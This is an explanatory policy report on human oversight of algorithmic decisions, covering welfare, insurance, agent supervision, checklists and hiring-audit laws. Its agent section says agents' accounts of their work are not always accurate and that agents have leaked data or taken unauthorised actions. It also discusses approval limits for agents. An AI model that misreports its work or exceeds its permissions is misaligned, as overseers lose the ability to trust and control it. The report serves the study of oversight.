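The share of families the teams investigated hardly varied with the tool's score, whether or not they could see it, but children did better when the teams could see it. An inspector who judged the teams by whether they investigated the highest scores would have thought they were ignoring the tool.

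Grimon and Mills estimate that the social workers with the tool also did better than the tool would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the tool decide was neither legal nor practical. The tool appeared to stop teams from investigating low-risk Black children much more often than other low-risk children, but the county is about 92% white and the sample included only 170 Black children. Hospital records also miss abuse that never leads to a hospital visit.

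### Welfare offices

In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials' decisions about childcare benefits then discriminated against minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested whether people deferred to such advice because it came from a computer, using two experiments with 605 and 904 citizens and a third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and believed that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it.

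In all three experiments, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert. They may still have used the advice poorly, because the result would have been the same if they trusted both sources too much.

The second experiment also varied the ethnic background of the person the prediction was about. Citizens followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about that person's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the benefits scandal, which broke shortly before the third experiment, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade as people forget the scandal. The decisions were also hypothetical, and officials with hundreds of real files may be less careful.

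From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups with different rights to help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that the software added up points from 24 questions. People who scored more than 22 went into the second group, which could get the widest range of help, while those who scored more than 59 went into the third, where in practice they got almost no training or subsidised work. The third group may have included 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

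Staff could change the result, but they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Mostly they lacked time to consider the decision in detail, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned a change. The rules also made it difficult to move a person to another group, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. Unemployed people had no right to challenge the result or ask for a person to reconsider it.

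In many offices, staff probably weren't reviewing the decisions. But staff could also influence the outcome when they interviewed the unemployed person, because they selected most of the answers from a list. Suppose a woman had 60 points, including seven for an answer recorded as "I have no chance of finding work – the employment agency should find me work". If her counsellor had instead recorded that she had a chance but needed support, she would have scored 53 and qualified for the second group, and the statistics would have shown no override.

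We don't know how often this happened. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff in some places adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person, while in others the computer's decision stood. These differences defeated one of the system's purposes, to treat people the same way across the country.

In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said the system was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. The national audit office found that it could lead to discrimination. A 2018 constitutional court ruling helped end the system, but on the formal ground that parliament should have decided which data the tool could use. None of this shows how many people were in the wrong group, or how many would have found work if staff had moved them.

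### Health insurance

The best-known report of review in name only comes from American health insurance. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims whose treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine claims and that the patients had already received their treatment.

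Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added no information about which of these rejections were correct. Some may have been, since a mismatch of codes can be a good reason not to pay.

Several states now require a clinician to make such decisions. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, lets software assist but allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna's rejections already had a doctor's name on them, so a rule about who decides would not be enough to stop the practice ProPublica described. Arizona's more specific law, which took effect in July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

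Denial rates alone can't show whether these laws work. A drop in an insurer's rate from 10% to 9% could mean that doctors are reading the files, or that patients are submitting different claims. The rate could also stay at 10% while decisions improved, if doctors approved more claims that deserved payment and refused more that did not. A better test would be to have outside doctors judge how many denials were wrong in random samples from the same insurer, in Arizona and in a state without such a law, before and after July 2026. Appeals are easier to count, but they come only from patients who know how to appeal and are well enough to do it.

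### What an override rate can tell us

The override rate is popular because it is easy to calculate. Poland's rate of about 1% could mean that reviewers missed errors or that the system made few. Here are two hypothetical offices that each make 10,000 decisions with the help of software.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the software | 100 | 2,000 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
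| Overrides that correct an error | 80 | 80 |
| Overrides that spoil a correct decision | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 1,940 |

Office A has accurate software and a reviewer who finds 80% of its mistakes, while Office B has poor software and a reviewer who finds only 4%. Both reviewers override 1% of decisions, and 80% of the overrides in each office are correct, so an inspector who examined every override would see no difference. The inspector would also have to check the decisions that the reviewers accepted, because a much larger share of those are wrong in Office B.

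The most useful extra step is to check a sample of the decisions that reviewers accepted. Each office could pick 300 at random and ask experts to decide the cases again without seeing what the software or the reviewer had concluded. The experts would probably find one mistake or none in Office A, and they would find about 58 in Office B. A check of this size might take a few weeks, and it would let each office estimate how often its reviewers accept mistakes, which it could not do even with years of override statistics.

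An office can also test reviewers by planting errors. If a manager slipped 50 files with a known mistake into each reviewer's normal work, the reviewer in Office A would catch about 40 and the one in Office B about two. The mistakes would have to resemble the software's real ones, and the manager would have to remove the files before they affected anyone. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than usual.

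Expert opinion is a poor substitute for data on outcomes when experts often disagree with each other. A lender can learn more by approving a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. A court can't release dangerous people as an experiment, but if it assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can compare the results of judges who often depart from the risk score with those of judges who rarely do. The comparison has to include both crimes and time in jail, because a judge could keep the number of crimes low by jailing everyone.

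Separate override rates for acceptances and rejections would also help, because a recruiter might change 10% of the software's decisions overall but none of its rejections. The UK regulator's evidence suggests this pattern. Rates by race, gender or district could show who benefits from the reviewer's discretion, as they did in Virginia. Offices should also record the time spent on each file and any changes to the answers that go into the software. A very short time is good evidence that nobody read the file, but a long one may only mean that the reviewer took a break.

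Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be the wrong response to absent reviewers. If a regulator required reviewers to override 5% of decisions, the reviewer in Office A would have to change 400 more. Only 20 of the software's errors remain uncorrected, so at least 380 of those changes would make a correct decision wrong.

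## What a reviewer needs, and the strain from software agents

Polish job-centre staff rarely changed the software's decisions, partly because they lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors. An agency with this problem could give its reviewers more time and better support. It could also stop counting a reviewer as a safeguard until someone has shown that the review catches mistakes, a step Green (2021) proposes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

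### Green's critique

Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies rely on officials to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence he reviewed suggested that people can't do this reliably. Green argues that the requirement can then cause harm, because it makes faulty tools look safe, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt them, and it lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

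Companies face a similar temptation to reassure people with the phrase "human in the loop" without showing that the human improves anything, which Wilson and colleagues call "humanwashing." They point out that a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. That exclusion would have given companies a good reason to say that a human played a role in their systems.

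Developers may also test a system less thoroughly if they count on a reviewer to catch its errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives this example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or unsuitable cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge the software.

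Green's claim about people's abilities looks too general. The clinicians who read knee scans corrected most of the AI's errors, and the Danish recruiters seem to have made the software's choices more balanced. But his complaint about missing evidence still holds, because few organisations seem to measure how many mistakes their reviewers catch.

He would replace the usual requirement with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and present evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

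A public hospital that wants ranking software might gather the evidence by giving its doctors 200 old cases that include 50 known mistakes. If the doctors corrected only ten of the mistakes, the hospital couldn't list their review as a safeguard. It would have to improve the review, find better software or keep the old waiting list. Under an ordinary oversight rule, the hospital could start using the software as soon as it named a doctor as the overseer.

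This resembles an ethics committee's review, except that the hospital must submit test results about its staff as well as its software. It would probably share some of the committees' weaknesses, since the people judging the evidence may not understand it. A strict demand for proof could also keep out useful tools. The Colorado county had to use risk scores for 17 months to learn that they seemed to help its social workers, so Green's rule would need to allow trials like that one before full approval. The proposal also covers only government, so it would not help someone whose bank refuses them a loan.

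### The case for repairing oversight

The EDPS accepts much of this criticism and warns that adding a person is unlikely, by itself, to prevent harmful decisions. But it blames many of the failures on poor design and working conditions, which organisations can change, and it would keep human oversight as one safeguard among several.

The reviewer is worth keeping partly because some problems appear only in individual cases. A welfare office can test its software on thousands of old claims and still not foresee a claimant whose employer reported the wrong income. An official who reads the file might help that person, even if the public approved the software a year earlier without anticipating the problem.

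The disagreement is only partial, because the EDPS also supports public evaluation and approval before an organisation uses a system, and would reject some uses outright, such as software that reads job applicants' emotions. It recommends six principles from the Oxford researcher Johann Laux, who assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or biased. Under these principles, organisations would justify each system in a detailed report, rotate their overseers, have several people decide together, keep each overseeing body's powers narrow, answer to the courts, and publish the results of tests of their oversight.

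The remaining dispute is whether an agency may start using a system before it has those results. The EDPS wants regular outside audits of reviewers but doesn't clearly require proof that the reviewers are effective before the system is used, whereas Green does. His stricter rule makes most sense when mistakes are hard to undo and the existing process works tolerably well, because waiting then does little harm.

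### The moral crumple zone

Some reviewers do more to protect the organisation than the public. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators switched off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times reported, "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

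The operators made serious mistakes, but blaming them alone leaves the other problems uncorrected. They had bad information because the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, and they estimated it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

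A person can be at fault and still take blame that belongs partly to a company. The safety driver in Uber's self-driving test car had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, and she was watching a television programme on her phone when the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. But according to the EDPS, crash investigators also found that Uber's design did too little to make sure she was supervising the car.

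*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse who has become the human in the loop for a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a drug that is dangerous for the patient, people blame the nurse for not catching it.

Elish relies on a few famous accidents and their news coverage, so her work can't show how often this happens. Experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) suggest that people do lean towards blaming the human. The 1,801 participants judged a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't show which member had caused the mistake.

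On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that human. They seemed to blame the AI less because they saw it as less free to choose its actions. But the cases were imaginary, and the comparison was between two team members. The results don't show whether the bank's managers or the software's supplier would escape blame, which matters more for Elish's argument.

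Misplaced blame makes further harm more likely because it draws attention away from the cause. A hospital that dismisses the nurse still has the same chatbot. The EDPS recommends asking why the system and its procedures let a mistake through, not only why the person at the screen missed it.

### The conditions for real oversight

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four requirements that Sterz and colleagues proposed. An effective overseer has the means to prevent harm, knows enough to recognise a risk, is in a fit state to act, and wants to do the job properly. An exhausted expert fails the third requirement, and an official who cares only about clearing the queue fails the fourth.

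Gaube and colleagues developed a more detailed framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It covers whether overseers have the right information and can pick out and correctly interpret the important parts. It also covers whether they have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether any available intervention would work in time.

The seminar's participants turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the checking to the other. An employer would want to know that before using the system, but the exercise didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions.

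Seven practical conditions follow from proposals like these. The evidence for them is very uneven.

| Condition | What an organisation would do | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Let reviewers change a decision themselves | Cases of failure without it, but no test of adding it |
| Time | Allow enough time to read the file | Experts disliked rapid checking; the effect of more time is unclear |
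| Training | Let reviewers practise on the system's mistakes | Mixed results |
| Independent information | Give reviewers evidence beyond the system's output | Encouraging results from experiments |
| No penalty for overriding | Judge overrides and acceptances by the same standard | Cases of failure without it, but no test of adding it |
| Planted errors | Mix known mistakes into normal work | In use for X-ray screening; effect on AI review unclear |
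| Published override figures | Report how often reviewers change decisions | Useful for starting an inquiry; no test of whether harm falls |

In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise the grades that schools had predicted. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. That power might have helped, but only if the group's members had noticed the problem in time.

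Giving reviewers enough time is probably the most expensive condition to meet. Reviewing the bank's 960 refusals for ten minutes each, instead of 30 seconds, would take 160 hours, or a day's work for 20 officers. A bank may not be willing to pay for this, which is another reason to concentrate on the refusals that people challenge.

In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or focus on borderline grades. Faas and colleagues ran the workshops to learn what reviewers need from a screen design, so the results don't show which approach finds the most mistakes.

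The results on training are mixed. The EDPS cites research suggesting that people who experience a system's failures during training are less prone to automation bias. Yet the clinicians who saw examples of the knee-scan AI's mistakes still made errors by following it. Experiencing a failure may teach people more than seeing an example of one. Any benefit may also fade quickly, since people in the small experiment with an AI agent seemed to become less careful after watching it succeed once.

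There is stronger evidence for giving reviewers independent information, as with the clinicians who had patients' medical histories and the law students who could check the court files. An explanation written by the software is no substitute. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. For work that isn't urgent, the EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's.

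Reviewers also respond to what their managers reward. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared income records automatically and sent people notices of supposed welfare debts. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

A penalty can have the same effect without anyone forbidding overrides. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the software is wrong about a claimant, so overriding it is the better decision. If managers investigate every override that turns out badly but never investigate a bad acceptance, the officer faces a 40% chance of investigation for overriding and none for accepting. Managers could remove this incentive by checking both kinds of decision equally often.

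Planted errors can keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. Some X-ray screening systems insert fake images of weapons or other threats at unpredictable times and immediately tell the screener whether they caught them. A reviewer who checks 100 decisions a day from software with a 1% error rate sees about one mistake a day. Four planted cases would raise that to about five. The planted cases could help the reviewer find a larger share of the real mistakes, but they might also make the reviewer too suspicious of correct decisions. The EDPS recommends the method but doesn't report how many more real threats screeners catch with it.

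Outsiders can use published figures to decide what to investigate. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The public would learn much more from knowing how many planted errors the officers caught.

These conditions also have to last. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the practice operators need to handle its failures. A radiologist who is excellent at spotting the AI's mistakes today may be worse at it after five years of mostly agreeing with the AI. Organisations could keep reviewers in practice by having them do some cases without the software, though those cases would take longer.

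### Three hours of checking for one hour of work

A software agent plans and takes many actions towards a goal with little human help. If a hospital asks one to fix a fault in its booking system, the agent might search hundreds of files, change the code, run tests and message the staff. A loan officer reviews one decision at a time, but each of the agent's decisions depends on many earlier ones.

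If the agent takes 500 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, the review takes:

500 × 20 seconds = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours

One agent would therefore keep nearly three people busy, and ten agents would need 28. If one person did all the checking and the agent had to wait for each approval, an hour of the agent's work would take almost four hours. The hospital might do better to have a programmer fix the fault.

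Twenty seconds may also be too short. A reviewer can see at a glance that the agent wants to delete a file, but finding out whether another program needs that file could take ten minutes. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user has to follow the agent's plan, its tools and its earlier actions while trying to do their own work. The agent's account of what it did is not always accurate, so reading it is a poor substitute for checking the result.

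People who constantly receive requests may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". This seems likely, because people pay less attention when errors are rare. But their article is an argument based on earlier research and users' own accounts, and it doesn't establish how many requests an hour a person can handle before approval becomes automatic.

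Suggested remedies include pausing the agent at important points, rotating reviewers, and teaching people to recognise their own fatigue. These are sensible and cheap enough to test. A company could randomly assign some teams to receive 20 requests an hour and others 200, plant a few harmless mistakes in both sets, and compare how many each group catches.

### How developers supervise agents

Programmers were among the first to use agents heavily. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most used agents every day.

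They did much of their supervision before the agent started, by writing instructions, listing things it must never delete, agreeing on a plan with it and breaking large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work. When they noticed a problem halfway through, some found it more reliable to stop the agent and start again than to correct it.

The developers talked most about reviewing the finished work. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly what the code did. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. The difference is reasonable, since a fault in a prototype usually matters less than one in a product that customers use.

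Many also took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed a summary of the changes. Some trusted the agent most when they knew least about the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said the code "looked legit".

Tests are the most defensible of these shortcuts, because a developer can run them on the finished code without relying on the agent's description. They still miss any fault that nobody thought to test for. If the agent also wrote the tests, the code and the tests may be based on the same misinterpretation of the task.

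Twelve of the developers worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and all were experienced users. Longer jobs are probably harder to supervise than the small tasks they mostly gave their agents. Interviews also can't measure how many faults the shortcuts let through. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read. That may be true, but having more output than anyone can read is also a good reason to limit what an agent can do on important systems.

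### Which actions should need approval

An organisation can require human approval for only some of an agent's actions. In this example, 25 of the agent's 500 actions each hour are risky or hard to reverse, such as making a payment, deleting records or writing to patients. The reviewer spends two minutes on each of those.

| Arrangement | Human time per hour of agent work | What it does well | Where it fails |
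|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 2.8 hours | Gives a person a chance to stop any action first | Slow, and likely to cause fatigue |
| Approve only risky or irreversible actions | 50 minutes | Leaves time to think about the actions that matter most | Misses harm from actions nobody thought to list |
| Watch, with power to stop | 1 hour, with one person per agent | Can end a task that is going wrong gradually | Often too late for a single fast action |

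Requiring approval only for risky actions looks best for most office work. If the agent attempts 100 harmful actions in a year and 80 of them are on the list of actions that need approval, a reviewer who catches 70% of those will stop 56. A reviewer who had to check every action would have a sixth of the time for each, and would need to catch more than 56 of the 100 harmful ones to do better.

The comparison depends on the list including most of the harmful actions. If only 30 of the 100 were on it, the same reviewer would stop just 21. The organisation should therefore keep checking unlisted actions for harm and update the list. It can also make some actions less risky. For example, if the hospital had a reliable backup of its booking system, it could let the agent edit the system without approval and require approval only for messages to patients, which it can't take back.

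A person watching an agent work at this speed may not be able to stop a harmful action in time. An agent that takes 500 actions an hour takes one about every seven seconds, so a payment may go through before the watcher has read the log entry. A stop button still helps with problems that build up slowly, such as an agent that keeps repeating a failed task. It works best when the agent also needs approval for actions that could do harm before anyone notices them.

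Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't compare these arrangements, and the figures here are invented. Trials with real agents could change the ranking, especially if reviewers approve 25 requests an hour as carelessly as 500.

### What regulators expect

Zhao reports in *China's new AI rules* that China introduced a regulatory measure on AI agents in July 2026, along with measures on AI ethics and on AI that imitates human companionship. Its earlier rules on generative AI had given only limited guidance on agents. Open-source agents had spread rapidly since late 2025, and security researchers had found that the agents could leak company data or take unauthorised actions.

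Zhao describes the new measures as more detailed, operational and risk-based than the broad principles before them. A risk-based approach is more compatible with approving selected actions than with approving every action. China's March measures on ethics review can also apply to agents, and agents that make highly autonomous decisions affecting safety or health would normally need expert re-examination.

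The EU and the UK rely more on general rules. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will apply to agents that companies use for high-risk purposes such as hiring, but it doesn't specify which of the agents' actions a person must approve. The UK's data protection regulator was still collecting evidence on agents in November 2026.

These rules may require oversight that isn't always possible. Gaube and colleagues warn that people may be unable to oversee systems of several interacting agents in real time, and that such systems may need built-in limits before anyone uses them. Green's test would be useful here because a company would have to show that its staff can supervise the agents at the speed they work. If the staff can't, the company would have to slow the agents down or restrict what they can do.

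## How checklists and audits compare

Ethics committees and human reviewers judge each case individually. Checklists and audits use questions or criteria set in advance, which leaves less to judgement and makes the work easier to repeat and its effects easier to study. In medicine, there is much better evidence on how checklists affect patients than on how ethics committees do.

### The surgical checklist

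A checklist can prevent harm in two ways. It reminds skilled people of steps they know but sometimes forget, such as giving an antibiotic before the first cut. It also makes a team stop and talk. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which staff go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. They confirm who the patient is and which part of the body they will operate on, introduce themselves by name and role, and discuss what might go wrong.

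*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical checklist. In 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals.

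| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the "before" group | 3,733 patients | 109,341 operations |
| Size of the "after" group | 3,955 patients | 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Both changes were statistically significant in the eight hospitals, but neither was in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death in Ontario runs from 20% lower to 3% higher, which is compatible with a modest benefit but rules out anything close to the halving of deaths in the earlier study. If the small difference in deaths in Ontario was real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations.

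Ontario's patients were safer to begin with, which probably explains part of the difference in results. In the 2009 study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four hospitals in poorer countries, but only from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four in richer countries, a drop that could have been due to chance. The eight hospitals also had local teams to introduce the checklist, and staff knew that researchers were collecting data. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from this extra attention.

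By their own figures, Ontario's hospitals used the checklist in nearly every operation. But the surgeon Lucian Leape, in a commentary published with the study, argued that the result was disappointing most likely because many teams had not really used the checklist. He also thought three months was too short to change how a team works. Even in the 2009 study, teams carried out all six safety steps that researchers tracked for only 57% of patients, up from 34%.

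A Norwegian trial supports the idea that the checklist itself can help. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced it in five surgical departments at two hospitals in random order, so departments still waiting for it served as the comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the drop in deaths was not statistically significant.

The steps on the checklist probably protect patients when teams carry them out, but a duty to report its use seems to do much less. Ontario's completion figures alone would have made the policy look like a great success.

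### Self-assessments for AI

Checklist answers are usually harder to verify in AI development than in surgery. Other people in the operating theatre can see whether the patient has had the antibiotic. If a developer ticks a box to confirm that the team has considered fairness, a colleague can't tell how long the team spent on it. The harm may also occur years later at another company, so nobody learns that the answer was careless.

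Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They concluded that a checklist could give worried employees a recognised way to raise problems, but could also reduce fairness to box-ticking. The risk seems greatest when someone fills in the checklist alone after the important decisions have been made, and when the answers have no consequences.

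The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, published in 2020 by an expert group that the European Commission set up, is vulnerable to this problem. It covers seven areas: human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. One question is whether the system has a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. An online version gives users a chart of their results and recommendations.

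The list is voluntary, nobody has to check the answers, and a poor result doesn't stop a project. The expert group sensibly recommended that designers, lawyers, managers and front-line staff complete it together, which might produce a conversation like the one surgeons have before an operation. But no published study appears to compare systems whose developers used the list with similar systems whose developers didn't.

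There is slightly more evidence on the checklist that NeurIPS introduced for authors in 2021, alongside its ethics review. The conference encouraged authors to discuss possible negative effects of their work and ways to reduce them, but leaving this out was not a reason for rejection. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues found such a discussion in about a third of the published papers and read a random sample of 231.

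Researchers proposed a way to reduce harm in only 26 of the 231 statements (11%), and described a step they had already taken in five (2.2%). In 33 statements, they attributed possible harm to malicious users, which can make it seem that only others can prevent it. In another 18, they wrote that theoretical work had no such effects.

These figures don't measure what the checklist changed. Some researchers may have made their systems safer without mentioning it, and some papers in pure theory may have had nothing to fix. Still, if answering the questions had often led to safer designs, more than five of the 231 statements would probably have described one.

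Feedback on checklist answers may help. In a trial at NeurIPS 2024, an AI assistant compared the checklist answers for 234 papers with the papers themselves. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 70% of authors who answered a survey found the assistant useful, and that some made substantial revisions. But the assistant gave better scores to invented justifications. The revisions were to papers, so we don't know whether any AI system became safer.

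A truthful answer can also mislead. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 topics. With the standard set-up, the model agreed with human coders on 69.6% of the questions. Yorke then kept only the questions for which all eight versions of the set-up chose the same topic, which raised the figure to 79.0% without changing any labels.

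A public body could therefore report an accuracy of either 70% or 79% for the same software. Yorke also examined 37 UK and EU documents on how public bodies should check AI and found that these bodies are generally expected to test it but can often choose the measures and acceptable results. Some freedom is reasonable, because software that sorts letters needs different tests from software that reads scans. But if a team only has to state on a form whether it tested its system, readers of the form can't tell whether the team picked the more flattering number.

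### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support administrative decisions about people. Officials answer questions about the software, its data and its possible effects on people's rights, health and finances. The assessment scores their answers, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines how much human involvement the decision needs.

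| Level | Score | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Software can decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Software can decide without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | A person must make the final decision |

Suppose a department's software for awarding grants gets a risk score of 56%, so an official must make each final decision. The department also answers questions about its safeguards, such as whether it has consulted experts and tested for bias. If those answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the questionnaire lowers the risk score by 15%, to about 48%, and the software can make decisions by itself.

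Rewarding safeguards in this way is reasonable if they work. But the officials who want the software also answer the questions, and they have a good reason to score themselves generously when a few extra points would save them the cost of reviewing every application. The score also depends much more on how seriously a decision affects people than on how often the software is wrong. Departments may therefore have to put people in charge of serious decisions even where human reviewers add more errors than they remove, while inaccurate software makes less serious decisions alone.

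Departments must publish the results, which lets outsiders look for implausible answers. The directive also requires an independent peer review for anything above Level I, so it doesn't rely on self-assessment alone. But the directive covers only government, and Colorado has dropped its planned assessments for private companies.

There appears to be no study of how often Canada's questionnaire has led a department to change or abandon a system, or of whether it has reduced the number of people who receive wrong decisions. Researchers could start by comparing the assessment that departments are supposed to complete early in the design with the one they are supposed to complete before launch. If the second version describes a new appeal process or better data, the researchers could ask the developers why they made the change.

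### What New York City requires

An outside audit should be more reliable than a self-assessment. New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial AI, under a law on software for hiring and promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* gives 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) and the department's rules set out these steps:

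1. The employer works out whether the law covers its software. It does if the employer relies only on the software's score or ranking, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.
2. An independent auditor examines the software no more than a year before the employer uses it, and again each year while it stays in use.
3. The auditor calculates how often applicants of each sex and each racial or ethnic group succeed, including combinations such as Black women.
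4. The employer posts a summary of the results on its website.
5. The employer tells applicants in New York City, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the software and what characteristics the software will assess.

Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

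The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most successful group. In an invented example, 400 men and 300 women apply to a delivery company for jobs as dispatchers. Software advances 120 of the men and 66 of the women:

- Men's selection rate: 120 ÷ 400 = 30%
- Women's selection rate: 66 ÷ 300 = 22%
- Women's impact ratio: 22% ÷ 30% ≈ 0.73

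If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. A low ratio may instead reflect differences in the groups' relevant experience, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove that the software is fair. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the delivery company would have to publish its 0.73 but could keep using the software unless another law prevented it.

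### How many employers have complied

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first large check. In October and November 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per company searching the websites of 391 employers, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

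The other 95% weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some didn't use such software, and others may have sent notices only to people who applied. An employer can also decide that the law doesn't cover it. If the delivery company says its recruiters give the interview more weight than the software's score, it doesn't need an audit, while a competitor using identical software might. Applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

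When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. All 23 may have been right, but nobody outside the companies can tell, which is what the study means by "null compliance". *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that software vendors lobbied for narrower definitions, and that interviewees familiar with the drafting blamed lobbying for the weak definition.

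A longer search found more audits, but still not many. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. They could find a matching 2024 report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year if the employer still uses the software.

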